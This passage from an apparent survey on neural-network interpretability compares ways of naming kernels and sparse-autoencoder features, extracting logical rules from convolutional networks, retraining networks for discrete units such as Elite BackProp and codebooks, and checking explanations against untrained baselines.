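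Dalal and colleagues considered a name confirmed if at least 80 percent of the images for that name activated the neuron. For the 50 neurons that fired on any image, they confirmed 27 names from GPT-4, 20 from concept induction and 8 from CLIP-Dissect. However, many of GPT-4's names repeat the classes the network had learned to distinguish, such as "kitchen" and "bathroom". These names are accurate but do little to explain how the network recognises a kitchen. Names from concept induction are more specific, but paid raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk found GPT-4's easier to understand. The raters preferred names written by humans to both.

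CLIP-Dissect assigned only 22 different names to the 64 neurons. One of them was "Mississauga", a Canadian city, for a neuron that fired on 30 percent of the pictures of Mississauga and 57 percent of the other pictures.

Rao and colleagues also used CLIP and a list of 20,000 words, but they named the directions of their dictionary without looking at any images. CLIP represents images and words as vectors in the same space, so each feature can take the name of the word whose vector points most nearly the same way:

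name of feature *c* = the word *v* with the largest cos(*d*ᶜ, *T*(*v*))

where *d*ᶜ is the feature's direction and *T*(*v*) is CLIP's vector for the word. A kernel in VGG16 has no such shortcut, because its axes don't belong to a space that also contains words.

The names depend on the word list. Two features got the name "tree", although one responded to Christmas trees and the other to trees in fields. When Rao and colleagues added "christmas tree" and "tree in field" to the list, each feature got the right name. When they removed "bridge", two features for bridges got the names "Prague" and "Lisbon". A rule that contained "Lisbon" would look like a claim about geography, though the feature detects a suspension bridge.

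Language models write most descriptions of text features. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes failures of the description from failures of the autoencoder. A description can miss a pattern in spelling or grammar, such as a feature that fires on misspellings like "freind" and "adress", or a shared context such as topic or tone. Better descriptions can fix these problems, but not a feature that fires on unrelated examples or two features that divide one concept arbitrarily. To tell these cases apart, Kim and colleagues compare descriptions from three language models with each other and with three automated scores, and ask people to judge selected features. Agreement between the models is useful evidence, but models with similar training may overlook the same pattern.

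### False alarms behind a confirmed name

A name can pass Dalal and colleagues' test even if the neuron also fires on most other images. The neuron named "building" responded to 89 percent of pictures of buildings but also to 72 percent of other pictures. In a smaller set of new pictures, it did not activate significantly more strongly for buildings than for other images (*p* = 0.10).

Even the crosswalk neuron is unreliable on its own. It fires on 89 percent of images with a crosswalk and 29 percent of images without one. If 10 percent of images show a crosswalk, then out of 1,000 images it fires on 89 with a crosswalk and 261 without. Only about a quarter of the images it fires on show a crosswalk, so someone who reads the symbol as "there is a crosswalk" will usually be wrong.

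Raising the activation threshold reduces false alarms. When any activation counted, the neuron responded to 28 percent of images without crosswalks. This fell to 6.8 percent with the threshold at a fifth of the neuron's maximum activation, and to 1.5 percent at two fifths. A higher threshold also misses more real crosswalks, so setting it requires deciding which error is worse.

Combining neurons also helps. Four neurons responded to skyscrapers, and the best of them by this test, neuron 22, fired on 99 percent of skyscraper pictures and 55 percent of others. A rule that required all four to fire would detect 81 percent of skyscrapers, with false alarms on 13 percent of other images. If the neurons made their mistakes independently, the false alarm rate would be about 7 percent, so they must share some of their mistakes. In this case the combination is a much better "skyscraper" symbol than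 any single neuron, but the label describes only the combination, and writing it next to each neuron would mislead readers.

### Are the kernels' own axes special?

If concepts were spread evenly over a layer's directions, there would be no reason to name its kernels rather than any other set of axes. Bau and colleagues tested whether concepts are spread this way, using the 256 kernels in the last convolutional layer of a version of AlexNet, an early image classifier, that was trained to recognise places. They applied a random rotation *Q* to the layer's output *f*(*x*), which replaces each kernel's output with a mixture of all 256 without losing information. They then repeated the naming procedure on the 256 new axes.

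The rotated axes matched 80 percent fewer distinct concepts than the original kernels. Bau and colleagues also tried partial rotations, and the number of matched concepts fell gradually as the rotation increased. The kernels' axes are therefore special, as Elhage and colleagues' argument about non-linear functions predicts. Kernel symbols are thus a far better starting point than arbitrary directions.

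The test doesn't show that kernels are the best directions. A random direction in 256 dimensions typically has a cosine of only about 0.06 with any given kernel, so it mixes everything the layer detects. Dictionary learning searches for useful directions, and it could find better ones than the kernels even if nearly all random directions are worse.

### Learned directions in convolutional networks

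In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) compared neurons with learned directions in an early layer of a ResNet50 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They averaged each kernel's activation map over all positions to get 256 values per image. They used several methods to find directions, including a sparse autoencoder and K-means, which groups the activations, with each group's centre serving as a direction.

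They used LPIPS, a measure of how alike two images look, to score each direction by the average similarity of the five images that activated it most. The K-means directions scored higher than the single neurons and all the other learned directions, averaging −0.0159 compared with −0.0188 for the best sparse autoencoder (the units are arbitrary). K-means applied to only the 128 least interpretable neurons found directions as clear as those it found in the 128 most interpretable ones, so neurons that are hard to interpret individually can contain clear information together.

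Klindt and colleagues take their results as consistent with superposition, but K-means did as well with 128 directions as with 512, and 128 directions can fit into 256 dimensions without overlapping. The neurons could instead simply be badly aligned with the layer's features.

No person judged the learned directions. To validate their method, Klindt and colleagues used data from an existing forced-choice test of single neurons. LPIPS predicted the participants' choices only moderately well, with an area under the curve of up to 0.71 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), and only in the early layers. The learned directions' advantage was also largest when similarity meant similar colours, and smaller when it meant belonging to the same category, which is what rules about scenes and objects mostly depend on.

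Gorton's study compares features with kernels more directly. She trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier whose kernels other researchers had catalogued in detail. Some of these kernels detect curves, each in a particular orientation, but no kernel covered certain orientations. Gorton generated curves of many orientations and sizes and measured the responses. Some features closely matched the known kernels, while others detected curves at several of the missing orientations. A rule over individual kernels has no symbol for curves at those orientations, even though the layer represents them.

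She also found features that separated mixed kernels into parts. One kernel that earlier researchers could not classify contributed to features for brightness gradients, colour contrast and complex edge patterns. Another kernel responded to boundaries with fur on one side, and the autoencoder split it into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one.

A third kernel responded to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder described it mainly with three features: one for each orientation and one that responded to both. Gorton suspected that the shared feature was an error and trained two more autoencoders with stronger sparsity penalties. The shared feature was weaker in both, and the other two were stronger. This result supports her suspicion but doesn't confirm it, because a strong enough penalty can also suppress a feature that the network uses.

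Gorton presents these as examples and doesn't claim to have tested the trend systematically. She doesn't report how many features are clear, and no group of people judged them. In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) extended the work to later layers with the same kind of evidence. He found features for animals facing left or right, for parts of animals and for particular breeds of dog. He trained his dictionaries on the ten positions with the largest activations in each image, so they may describe weak responses less well.

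### Asking people

*Local vs distributed representations* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments with a total of 560 participants. Participants did a forced-choice task with images that strongly activated each unit, either a single neuron or a direction learned from a whole layer. They found the learned directions easier to interpret, especially in the deepest layers. The learned directions also contributed more to the network's decisions.

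Colin and colleagues' results are the strongest human evidence for learned directions in vision, and they pose a problem for rules over kernels. Townsend and colleagues got their most faithful programs from the last convolutional layers, where these results suggest that single units are hardest to understand relative to learned directions. But Colin and colleagues built their task around strong activations, so it doesn't test a symbol's threshold.

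Rao and colleagues also asked people to judge units, using images from three datasets. Participants rated whether the images that most activated a unit had something in common, and whether the unit's name described them. Dictionary features were significantly more consistent than CLIP's own neurons, and their names were generally more accurate. Part of the difference in accuracy may come from the naming methods, since they named the neurons with CLIP-Dissect and the features by comparing directions with words. This doesn't affect the consistency ratings. Features whose directions matched no word well got low consistency ratings, so some features probably had no meaning that people could recognise.

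### Tests of vision autoencoders in 2026

Recent results are less encouraging. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted the simulation test from language to images. They divided each image into 16 squares and had one model describe every square in words. A language model, Gemma, used the descriptions and a feature's strength in each square to describe what the feature seemed to detect, then predicted the feature's strengths in new images.

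People also attempted the task. Of 21 participants, 16 gave usable answers about two features, one for branches and one for water. Instead of captions, participants saw the images with the strength of each square marked as low, medium or high. Most recognised branches and water, but predicting the strengths was harder. The average correlation between their predictions and the real strengths was 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, compared with 0.66 and 0.88 for Gemma. One participant could see what separated low from medium but not medium from high. People understood what these two features represented better than how strong they were, which is a point in favour of on/off units, though two features are too few to generalise from.

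Gemma's scores correlated with the participants' scores at 0.62 across 14 images. With so few images, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87, so the automated test may be strongly or only weakly related to human understanding.

Chiaburu and colleagues then scored three types of autoencoder on three vision models and three sets of images. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations well, but their interpretability scores were low. The average score over the nine pairs of model and image set was 0.35 for MP-SAE, 0.26 for ordinary ReLU autoencoders and 0.08 for TopK. Two of the three types were hardly sparse. About half of the ReLU autoencoder's 12,288 features were active on each patch, and TopK kept 20 percent, or about 2,460. Both counts are well above the layers' 384 or 768 dimensions. MP-SAE used at most 100 features and scored highest, so the low scores of the other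 two may reflect their settings more than learned features in general.

Comparing the features with the vision model's own units gave mixed results. In the final layer of DINOv2, one of the three vision models, features scored 0.35 on the simulation test and the original units scored 0.28. In the three earlier layers, the original units often produced no usable score, leaving only 73, 33 and 19 of the 200 selected units, so those results are much weaker evidence.

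The original units scored slightly higher in every layer on a second measure, the monosemanticity score, with 0.060 against 0.050 in the final layer. The score adds up the similarity of every pair of images, weighted by how strongly both activate the unit, and divides by the total number of pairs. This formula penalises rare features. A feature that fires at full strength on ten identical images out of 1,000 and on nothing else has a very clear meaning but scores only 90/999,000, or 0.00009. This may partly explain why Chiaburu and colleagues found that the two measures disagreed.

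In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained a classifier to recognise 70 families of aircraft, then trained a dictionary of 8,192 features on its last convolutional stage. The dictionary explained 99.8 percent of the variance. Sharma chose eight features that looked interpretable and examined the 50 image patches that activated each most strongly. None of the eight responded cleanly to a single part of an aircraft.

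One feature mostly detected rear landing gear but sometimes responded to the engine area, and the 50 patches that activated it most strongly all came from Boeing 737s. The name "landing gear" would be too broad, because the feature may ignore the landing gear of other aircraft, and too narrow, because it also covers engines. Another feature combined areas around the wings and engines of Boeing 747s. Such features mix a part with its surroundings and with the class the network predicts.

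Blurring the images gave further evidence of this mixing. When Sharma blurred the patch where a feature was strongest, its activation fell by 0.31 on average. When he blurred the three-by-three area around that patch, it fell by 1.58, compared with 0.29 for a random three-by-three area. So the feature depends on much more than the patch a reader sees. Some of this comes from the network rather than the dictionary, because each position in a late layer already combines information from a large part of the image.

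Sharma studied one network and judged the features himself, so his results don't show how common such mixtures are. But he picked features for their clarity, and a random sample would probably be less clear.

Compact features may be easier for people to understand. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) ran human experiments on six vision models and found that those whose features produced simpler heatmaps tended to score higher on all three measures of interpretability. Only the correlation with one measure, agreement, was statistically significant (*ρ* = −0.88, *p* = 0.021). With three measures and six models, even this result could be due to chance.

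### Do language models agree?

People also rate learned features as more interpretable than neurons in language models. For *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), crowdworkers read text that activated a unit, described the unit and rated its interpretability from 0 to 100. Random features averaged 52.8 and random neurons 32.6. Features involved in a particular task scored higher, averaging 62.3 for subject-verb agreement and 81.5 for a task based on short biographies. Neurons selected for subject-verb agreement averaged only 30.2, so choosing neurons that matter for a task didn't make them more interpretable.

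These ratings measure whether a person thinks a unit is clear. Someone can be confident in a description that fails on new text, so the ratings are weaker evidence than correct predictions would be. The annotators also weren't a random sample of people. Still, the 20-point difference agrees with what Colin and colleagues found in vision, and the same accident of procedure is unlikely to explain both results when the networks are so different.

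Shabalin and Piotrowski found, however, that the strongest activations of neurons are about as easy to interpret as those of transcoder features. If the same is true for human readers, a high activation threshold would remove much of the neurons' disadvantage in language models. It may help less in the deep layers of vision models, where people found single neurons harder to understand even from the images that activated them most.

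## Retraining the network so that discrete units suffice

Rules that treat a finished network's kernels as on or off lose whatever the network stored in the strength of the kernels' responses. The alternative is to train or fine-tune the network so that little is lost when its units are read this way. The ERIC team soon turned to this. *Understanding neural networks with neural-symbolic integration* (Research Outreach, 2021), a feature article that the team approved, reports that they couldn't always see what the images that activated a kernel had in common, and that some kernels seemed to respond to nearly the same thing. They wanted the network to learn "tidier" representations.

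### Tying each class to a few kernels

Their method, Elite BackProp, adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss. Ngan and colleagues used it for their X-ray networks. Kasioumis, Townsend and Inakoshi (2021), in *Elite BackProp*, keep a running total of how strongly each kernel responds to the images of each class. The *K* kernels with the highest totals are the "elite" of that class. For an image of the class, the penalty is

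penalty = *λ* Σ *w*ⱼ*a*ⱼ

where *a*ⱼ is kernel *j*'s average activation on the image. The weight *w*ⱼ is 0 for elite kernels. For any other kernel it is the kernel's total divided by the total of the lowest-ranked elite kernel. Suppose *K* is 2 and four kernels have totals of 10, 8, 6 and 1 for streets. The kernels with totals of 6 and 1 get weights of 0.75 and 0.125, so the penalty is heaviest for the kernel that narrowly missed the elite. A kernel can be elite for several classes, which allows one tree kernel to serve both forest roads and streets.

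Kasioumis and colleagues trained VGG16 on three kinds of road and on six kinds of animal, then extracted decision trees from the last convolutional layer. They compared Elite BackProp with other ways of making activations sparse. In the table, "low average" training pushes every kernel towards a low average activation, and "strongest only" training keeps only the largest activations in the layer. Accuracy and fidelity are percentages, averaged over three runs.

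| Classes and training | Network accuracy | Rule accuracy | Fidelity | Distinct symbols | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads, ordinary | 87.5 | 79.0 | 82.4 | 44 | 56 |
| Roads, low average | 88.9 | 79.0 | 84.4 | 19 | 36 |
| Roads, strongest only | 89.3 | 80.9 | 86.5 | 31 | 45 |
| Roads, Elite BackProp | 89.5 | 84.5 | 89.9 | 12 | 36 |
| Animals, ordinary | 86.5 | 57.2 | 57.7 | 54 | 63 |
| Animals, low average | 87.9 | 58.1 | 59.3 | 42 | 41 |
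| Animals, strongest only | 91.9 | 70.4 | 71.2 | 48 | 53 |
| Animals, Elite BackProp | 89.2 | 71.5 | 72.7 | 26 | 32 |

Elite BackProp did not reduce the network's accuracy, and the rules used far fewer symbols. Tying kernels to classes probably matters as well as sparsity, because low-average training on roads made the activations almost exactly as sparse but gave 5.5 points lower fidelity. Elite BackProp's advantage was smaller on animals, where keeping only the strongest activations gave nearly the same fidelity and a more accurate network, though the rules used almost twice as many symbols. Even with Elite BackProp, the rules' predictions differed from the network's on more than a quarter of the animal images.

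Kasioumis and colleagues also show a kernel that responded to trees, roads and cyclists before the extra training and only to trees afterwards. They picked this example by hand, so it doesn't show how many kernels became clearer. The network can also get around the penalty by shrinking a kernel's activations and enlarging the next layer's weights to compensate. Kasioumis and colleagues recommend limiting those weights, although doing so made no significant difference in their preliminary tests.

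NeSyFOLD's programs also shrink when the network is trained this way. *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters* (Padalkar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a program with 7 conditions for desert roads, forest roads and streets, compared with 26 for an ordinary network, and one with 99 conditions for the 43 traffic signs, compared with 418. Sawant and Krejčí write that the reduction is often more than 60 percent, and it is for five of the seven sets of classes. Accuracy rose from 75 to 85 percent on the traffic signs but fell by a point on both sets of roads. For ten kinds of room, the program's output still matched the network's on only 49 percent of images.

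### Training kernels towards zero and one

Padalkar and colleagues blame the remaining gap on binarising after training. Elite BackProp reduces the number of kernels that matter, but their values stay graded because the layers that follow were trained to use graded values. Padalkar and colleagues therefore train the values themselves towards 0 and 1. They assign *K* kernels to each class, usually 5 for small sets of classes and 20 for large ones. An assigned kernel has a target *t* of 1 on every image of its class, and all other kernels have a target of 0. The kernel's current value is

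*s* = 1 / (1 + e^−(norm − *θ*))

where the norm and the threshold *θ* are the same as in NeSyFOLD. The added loss is the average over kernels and images of

−*t* log *s* − (1 − *t*) log(1 − *s*)

and it counts five times as much as the ordinary classification loss.

After training, Padalkar and colleagues round *s* to 0 or 1 and learn rules as before. Rounding *s* gives the same result as comparing the norm with *θ*, so the symbol works as it did in NeSyFOLD. Retraining changes how close the norms lie to the threshold. If *θ* is 5, a norm of 5.1 gives an *s* of 0.52, and a norm of 9 gives 0.98. For an assigned kernel, the loss falls from 0.64 to 0.02 between these two norms, so training moves the norm away from the point where a small change would flip the symbol. Subtracting *θ* is essential because norms are never negative, and without the subtraction *s* can't fall below 0.5. When they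 left it out, accuracy on ten kinds of room dropped to 8 percent, no better than guessing.

The best of their five training strategies assigned kernels to classes at random:

| Classes | Accuracy: Elite BackProp | Fidelity: Elite BackProp | Size: Elite BackProp | Accuracy: class-specific | Fidelity: class-specific | Size: class-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom, bedroom | 92 | 93 | 12 | 98 | 98 | 5 |
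| The same and kitchen | 86 | 87 | 16 | 95 | 95 | 7 |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 91 | 92 | 7 | 97 | 97 | 7 |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | 78 | 82 | 23 | 89 | 89 | 18 |
| Five kinds of room | 67 | 70 | 30 | 75 | 75 | 8 |
| Ten kinds of room | 44 | 49 | 65 | 61 | 63 | 29 |
| 43 traffic signs | 85 | 85 | 99 | 95 | 95 | 43 |

On average the programs are 9 points more accurate and 53 percent smaller, and the networks are as accurate as before, so the average gap between network and program shrank from 12 points to 3. The gap is larger for the rooms, where the program is still 10 points behind the network with five classes and 8 points behind with ten.

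These are the best figures for rules over kernels on these classes, but we may learn little from them about how the network recognises anything. An assigned kernel's target depends only on the class, so a bathroom kernel has to be on for every bathroom, whether the photograph shows a toilet, a sink or just tiles. If training succeeded completely, each symbol would just stand for a class, and the rule "if kernel 145, then bathroom" would repeat the answer. The program for 43 traffic signs has 43 conditions, an average of one per class, as one would expect from such symbols. This is ideal by program size, the usual measure of interpretability for rules.

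Random assignment can also make kernels polysemantic. If each of 43 signs is assigned 20 of the layer's 512 kernels at random, about half of the kernels will belong to two or more unrelated signs.

Padalkar and colleagues offer evidence that the kernels do detect objects. They overlaid kernels' maps on the photographs that activated them most and found that the maps highlighted toilets and sinks in bathrooms, beds in bedrooms, and stoves and cabinets in kitchens. But they looked at one kernel per class and three photographs per kernel. A kernel that detected bathrooms rather than toilets would also respond most strongly where the toilet is, because the toilet is what distinguishes a bathroom from other rooms.

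In another of their strategies, Padalkar and colleagues dropped the classification loss. The network's average accuracy was then 26 percent, close to guessing, and the rules agreed with its output on 24 percent of images. Yet the rules were right 79 percent of the time. This is less remarkable than they say, because the added loss uses the class labels and so trains the kernels to classify even when the layers after them learn nothing. The rules are a good classifier here, but they don't explain how the network classifies images.

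The results also support the diagnosis less strongly than they seem to. The gap shrank when training prepared the kernels for binarising, but the same training turned the kernels into class detectors, and short rules over class detectors would do well anyway. A researcher could separate the two effects by pushing every kernel's value towards 0 or 1 without specifying which classes should activate it.

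### Keeping the order of the neurons

*Learning local discrete features in explainable-by-design convolutional neural networks* (Kaplanoglou and Diamantaras, 2024) proposes ExplaiNet, a network whose discrete units are ranked lists of neurons rather than on/off values. Each list gives the most active neurons at one position in the image, in order of strength. It records, for example, that "fur" was stronger than "grass", but not by how much.

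To make the order more stable, they add a layer that strengthens the leading neuron:

*z* = *a*(1 + softmax(*a*))

For activations of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the outputs are 3.33, 1.24 and 0. The strongest neuron goes from twice as active as the next one to 2.7 times as active. Kaplanoglou and Diamantaras report that the modified networks are at least as accurate as the unmodified ones on several sets of very small images.

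Filling four places from 64 neurons gives about 15 million possible ordered lists, though only a tiny fraction occur in a trained network. To shorten the vocabulary further, Kaplanoglou and Diamantaras use an algorithm that biologists developed to find recurring patterns in DNA. DNA has four letters, so they write each neuron's number in base 4. As a result, the algorithm treats two neurons whose numbers share digits as partly alike, although the numbering is arbitrary. A simple probabilistic classifier then predicts the class from the patterns found in the image.

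ExplaiNet still predicts from the graded activations. The patterns are a separate explanation, so their fidelity has to be measured, as with ERIC.

### Replacing activations with codes

*Codebook Features* retrains the network to run on discrete units. It starts with a trained language model and inserts a codebook, a list of typically 10,000 learned vectors called codes, after each attention head or each MLP layer. For every token, the codebook selects the *k* codes whose directions are closest to that of the activation and outputs their sum. Each code is either added at a fixed length or left out, so the strength of the original activation is lost. The method then trains the whole model further on its usual task, with a second loss that keeps the codes close to the activations they replace.

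One motive, shared with binary SAEs, is that a direction's meaning can change with its strength. If later weights compute softmax(*x*, 2*x* − 1, 5*x* − 7) from a strength *x*, the first output is largest when *x* is below 1, the second when *x* is between 1 and 2, and the third when *x* is above 2, so one direction carries three separate signals.

How much performance the model loses depends on how many codes it may use. These results are for a 24-layer model with 410 million parameters on Wikipedia text. The grouped version splits each MLP layer's output into 16 pieces, each with its own codebook.

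| Model | Loss | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 410M, no codebooks | 2.41 | 50.5% |
| 410M, attention codebooks, *k* = 64 | 2.55 | 48.4% |
| 410M, attention codebooks, *k* = 8 | 2.74 | 46.7% |
| 410M, MLP codebooks, *k* = 100 | 3.03 | 42.5% |
| 410M, grouped MLP codebooks, *k* = 64 | 2.57 | 48.5% |
| 160M, no codebooks | 2.72 | 46.8% |

With eight codes per attention head, the model does about as well as one with 160 million parameters. The loss rises by 0.33, so the typical probability of the correct token falls to 72 percent of its former value. Eight codes per head is also less compact than it sounds, because the model has 16 heads in each of its 24 layers, which makes 3,072 active codes for every token.

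Each codebook replaces the output of one head, which has 64 numbers, so its codes should be compared with 1,024 bits. The paper gives the capacity of eight codes as 91 bits, which makes the compression about 11-fold. The paper instead compares them with a vector of 1,024 numbers, or 16,384 bits, which would put the compression at about 180-fold.

The codebooks' accuracy depends largely on fine-tuning the model around them. In a separate test, the attention codebooks reached 46.2 percent accuracy when the whole model was trained and 31.2 percent when only the codebooks were. Better tuning might narrow the gap, but a 15-point difference suggests that the original model did not store its information in a form that eight unscaled codes can capture.

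A small artificial task lets researchers check what the codes mean. The text consists of two-digit numbers from 00 to 99, each representing a state that only ten others can follow. The model represents each token with 128 numbers, so it can't give each combination of a state and the next digit its own neuron. Codes identified individual states with an average precision of 97.1 percent, compared with 70.5 percent for the best neuron at the same recall. When the researchers replaced the MLP codes for one state and digit with those for another, the model's predictions nearly matched those it makes for the other state.

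However, these results come from the version that is easiest to interpret, which has one code per head and per MLP layer. It produced valid transitions only 63.7 percent of the time, compared with 96.8 percent for the original model and 95.8 percent for a version with 128 codes.

In the later layers, different states often share a code, so codes can also be polysemantic when named by the current state. But states that share a code tend to have similar successors, so the code may have a single meaning, such as "states followed by these numbers". On ordinary text, one code related to fighting activates on "the" next to "quarrel" but not on "quarrel" itself, perhaps because the model stores information in neighbouring tokens. Codes matched simple text patterns, such as years beginning with 2, with precision more than 30 points higher than that of the best neurons. This comparison favours the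 codes because the researchers wrote the patterns for codes that already looked clear, although they searched all the neurons for the best competitor.

### Removing connections instead of strengths

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) leave the activations graded and remove most of the weights. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one in 1,000 non-zero in the sparsest models. A neuron with few input and output connections can't easily spread a concept over many places. They also mildly limit activations, allowing one in four to be non-zero.

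They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that still solves it when every other node is fixed at its average value. A node here is a single neuron or a single channel through which a layer reads or writes. At the same overall loss, the circuits in sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models. Removing only the circuit's nodes badly damaged performance, so the rest of the network couldn't do the tasks well without them.

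These circuits are small enough to check, node by node, whether an on/off value would suffice. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron is positive on any opening quotation mark, and replacing its value with an on/off value would probably change little. Another neuron is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. One on/off symbol can't distinguish between a double mark, a single mark and no mark, so this neuron needs two symbols.

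The node that is hardest to approximate with a step function belongs to the circuit that decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and writes the result to one channel, where its size represents nesting depth. A second head applies a soft threshold to this value. Suppose each open bracket contributes 1. After ten tokens, a flat list gives 1/10 and a nested list 2/10, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. After 40 tokens, the nested list gives 2/40, or 0.05, which is below the threshold.

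Gao and colleagues correctly predicted from this circuit that the model would fail on long nested lists. Such lists also made ordinary models of similar ability fail. A symbol named "nested list" would have hidden this weakness. Replacing the channel with a step at the second head's threshold could keep nearly the same behaviour on this task, but the step would mean "many open brackets for the length of the text". Finding that meaning requires knowing how the graded value arises.

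Even these circuits are slow to interpret. Gao and colleagues spent about a day of a researcher's time on each of the three they interpreted by hand, and chose those three because they looked simple. Some nodes with a clear role in a task also responded to other things in ordinary code.

### A sparse concept layer with rules on top

Vision transformers have no kernels that act as ready-made symbols, so they are a natural place to combine learned features with logical rules. *Symbolic Rule Extraction from Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers* (Padalkar and Gupta, 2025) does this with a system called NeSyViT. It adds a linear layer, modelled on sparse autoencoders, that takes the transformer's attention-weighted image patches as input. Each neuron is meant to stand for one visual concept. NeSyViT binarises the neurons and passes them to FOLD-SE-M, NeSyFOLD's rule-learning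 algorithm, and the resulting rules make the final decision.

Three terms in the training loss shape NeSyViT's concept layer. An *ℓ*₁ penalty keeps few neurons active, an entropy term favours clear-cut values, and a supervised contrastive loss makes representations similar within a class and dissimilar between classes. None of these terms requires the layer to reconstruct the transformer's activations, so it can discard anything that doesn't help to separate the classes. An ordinary sparse autoencoder does have to reconstruct the activations, which ties its features to the layer it explains.

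Padalkar and Gupta report accuracy 5.14 percent better than that of the standard vision transformer, whereas ERIC had 10-point losses. This doesn't establish that on/off units and rules preserve accuracy, because the standard transformer is a different network with different training. The contrastive loss could improve the representation by itself, in which case a graded classifier on the same layer might do better still. Two further runs would settle this. One would keep the concept layer and all three loss terms but classify with graded values and a weighted sum. The other would binarise the values and keep the weighted sum. The difference in accuracy between those two runs would show the effect of binarising the values, and the difference between the second run and the full system would show the effect of replacing the weighted sum with rules.

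The rules make NeSyViT's final decision, so they describe that step exactly. Everything below the concept layer is still an ordinary transformer, and the rules don't explain why a concept neuron switched on. The contrastive loss also uses class labels, so some of these neurons may stand for classes instead of concepts, as the class-specific kernels probably do.

### Explaining a different network

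The main objection to all these methods is that they explain the new network, not the original. *Codebook Features* acknowledges this and notes that dictionary learning usually leaves the network unchanged. High fidelity doesn't answer the objection, because Padalkar and colleagues compare their rules with the retrained network. For bathrooms and bedrooms, the networks trained with Elite BackProp and with class-specific kernels are both 97 percent accurate, yet two such networks could disagree on as many as 6 percent of images. Even where they agree, they may rely on different evidence. For example, the kernel that responded to trees, roads and cyclists before Elite BackProp responded only to trees afterwards, so a rule about trees would be correct only for the new network.

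This matters most when someone wants to investigate a network that is already in use. Ngan and colleagues found a rule for COVID-19 that involved the greyness of the X-ray, but they had trained their networks with Elite BackProp. If a hospital were using an ordinarily trained network, the rule would be a reason to check that network for the same flaw, but not evidence that it had one. Retraining could also remove a flaw, and the rules would then look reassuring even though the hospital's network still had it.

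The reply is that people can deploy the retrained network, so the explanation only has to fit the system they use. This is a good reply for image classifiers with a few classes. Elite BackProp doesn't measurably reduce the network's accuracy, and the class-specific rules are slightly more accurate than the networks they explain on the four smallest sets of classes. Someone who needs to tell three kinds of road apart has little reason to prefer the original network.

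The drawbacks are much greater for language models. The 410-million-parameter model with attention codebooks is only as accurate as a model with less than half as many parameters, and even with a fast search for the closest codes it generates 7.2 tokens per second instead of 14.8. Gao and colleagues say that weight-sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run and will probably never match the most capable models. They also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing interpretability.

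Gao and colleagues therefore try to connect the sparse model to an ordinary one. They train it alongside an already trained dense model, with "bridges" before every attention and MLP layer that translate between the two models' activations. Each bridge resembles a sparse autoencoder whose features are the sparse model's own activations. During training they run mixtures of the two models, switching from one to the other at a bridge, and keep the KL divergence between the mixtures' outputs and the dense model's output low.

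The early results are promising, and the approach would let researchers study a behaviour in the readable model and then test the finding in the original. But even if the two models match at the bridges, their computations between bridges can differ. A dense layer could reach the same activations through thousands of small contributions where the sparse layer uses three connections. The sparse circuit would then summarise the result correctly but misdescribe how the dense layer computed it.

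## Checking that the explanation describes the network

Suppose that every street in a set of photographs contains both a crowd and tall buildings, that no other scene contains either, and that the network recognises streets only by the buildings. The rule "if crowd, then street" would match the network's answer on every photograph, so a fidelity score couldn't reveal that the network doesn't use the crowd. Similarly, if a feature fires reliably on crowds and has an accurate name, an interpretability score can't reveal that the later layers don't use it.

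### Explaining an untrained network

If a score is as high for an untrained network as for a trained one, it can't be measuring what training produced. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with copies that had random weights. Some copies had new weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and others had the model's weights from before training. As a control, they replaced a trained model's usual token vectors with random noise, drawn again each time a token appeared.

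A language model described 100 features from each SAE, and Heap and colleagues scored the descriptions with fuzzing. For the largest model, features from the random copies scored about as well as features from the trained model, while the control scored close to chance. For the smallest models, features from the trained model scored higher than those from the random copies.

Random weights can produce clear features because a word always enters the network as the same vector, and random layers transform this vector while preserving information about which word it came from. An SAE could therefore find a feature for "Tuesday" in a network that has learned nothing about days. The control removes the consistent link between word and vector, which probably explains its low scores.

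Heap and colleagues then measured how many different tokens each feature responds to, using the entropy

*H* = −Σ *q*ₜ log₂ *q*ₜ

where *q*ₜ is the share of the feature's activation that falls on token *t*, in the passages that activate it most. A feature that fires on one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight has an entropy of 3. In trained models the entropy rose in later layers, while in random copies it tended to stay low. Training did change the features, but fuzzing gave a feature for a single word as much credit as a feature for a broader idea. High entropy isn't enough either, since the control's meaningless features also had it.

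Heap and colleagues cite other work that found clearer differences between trained and random networks. In a 2023 study by Bricken and others, interpretability scores distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones. In work on chess by Karvonen and others, researchers using SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks.

A better baseline for rules over kernels would keep the trained network's predictions but take the kernel symbols from an untrained copy. If the predictions also came from an untrained VGG16, it might give nearly every photograph the same class, and a program with one rule and no conditions would then have almost perfect fidelity. If rules over the untrained kernels agreed with the trained network almost as often as rules over its own kernels, high fidelity would show only that 512 measurements of an image are enough to distinguish three kinds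 of road. Townsend and colleagues did not run this baseline.

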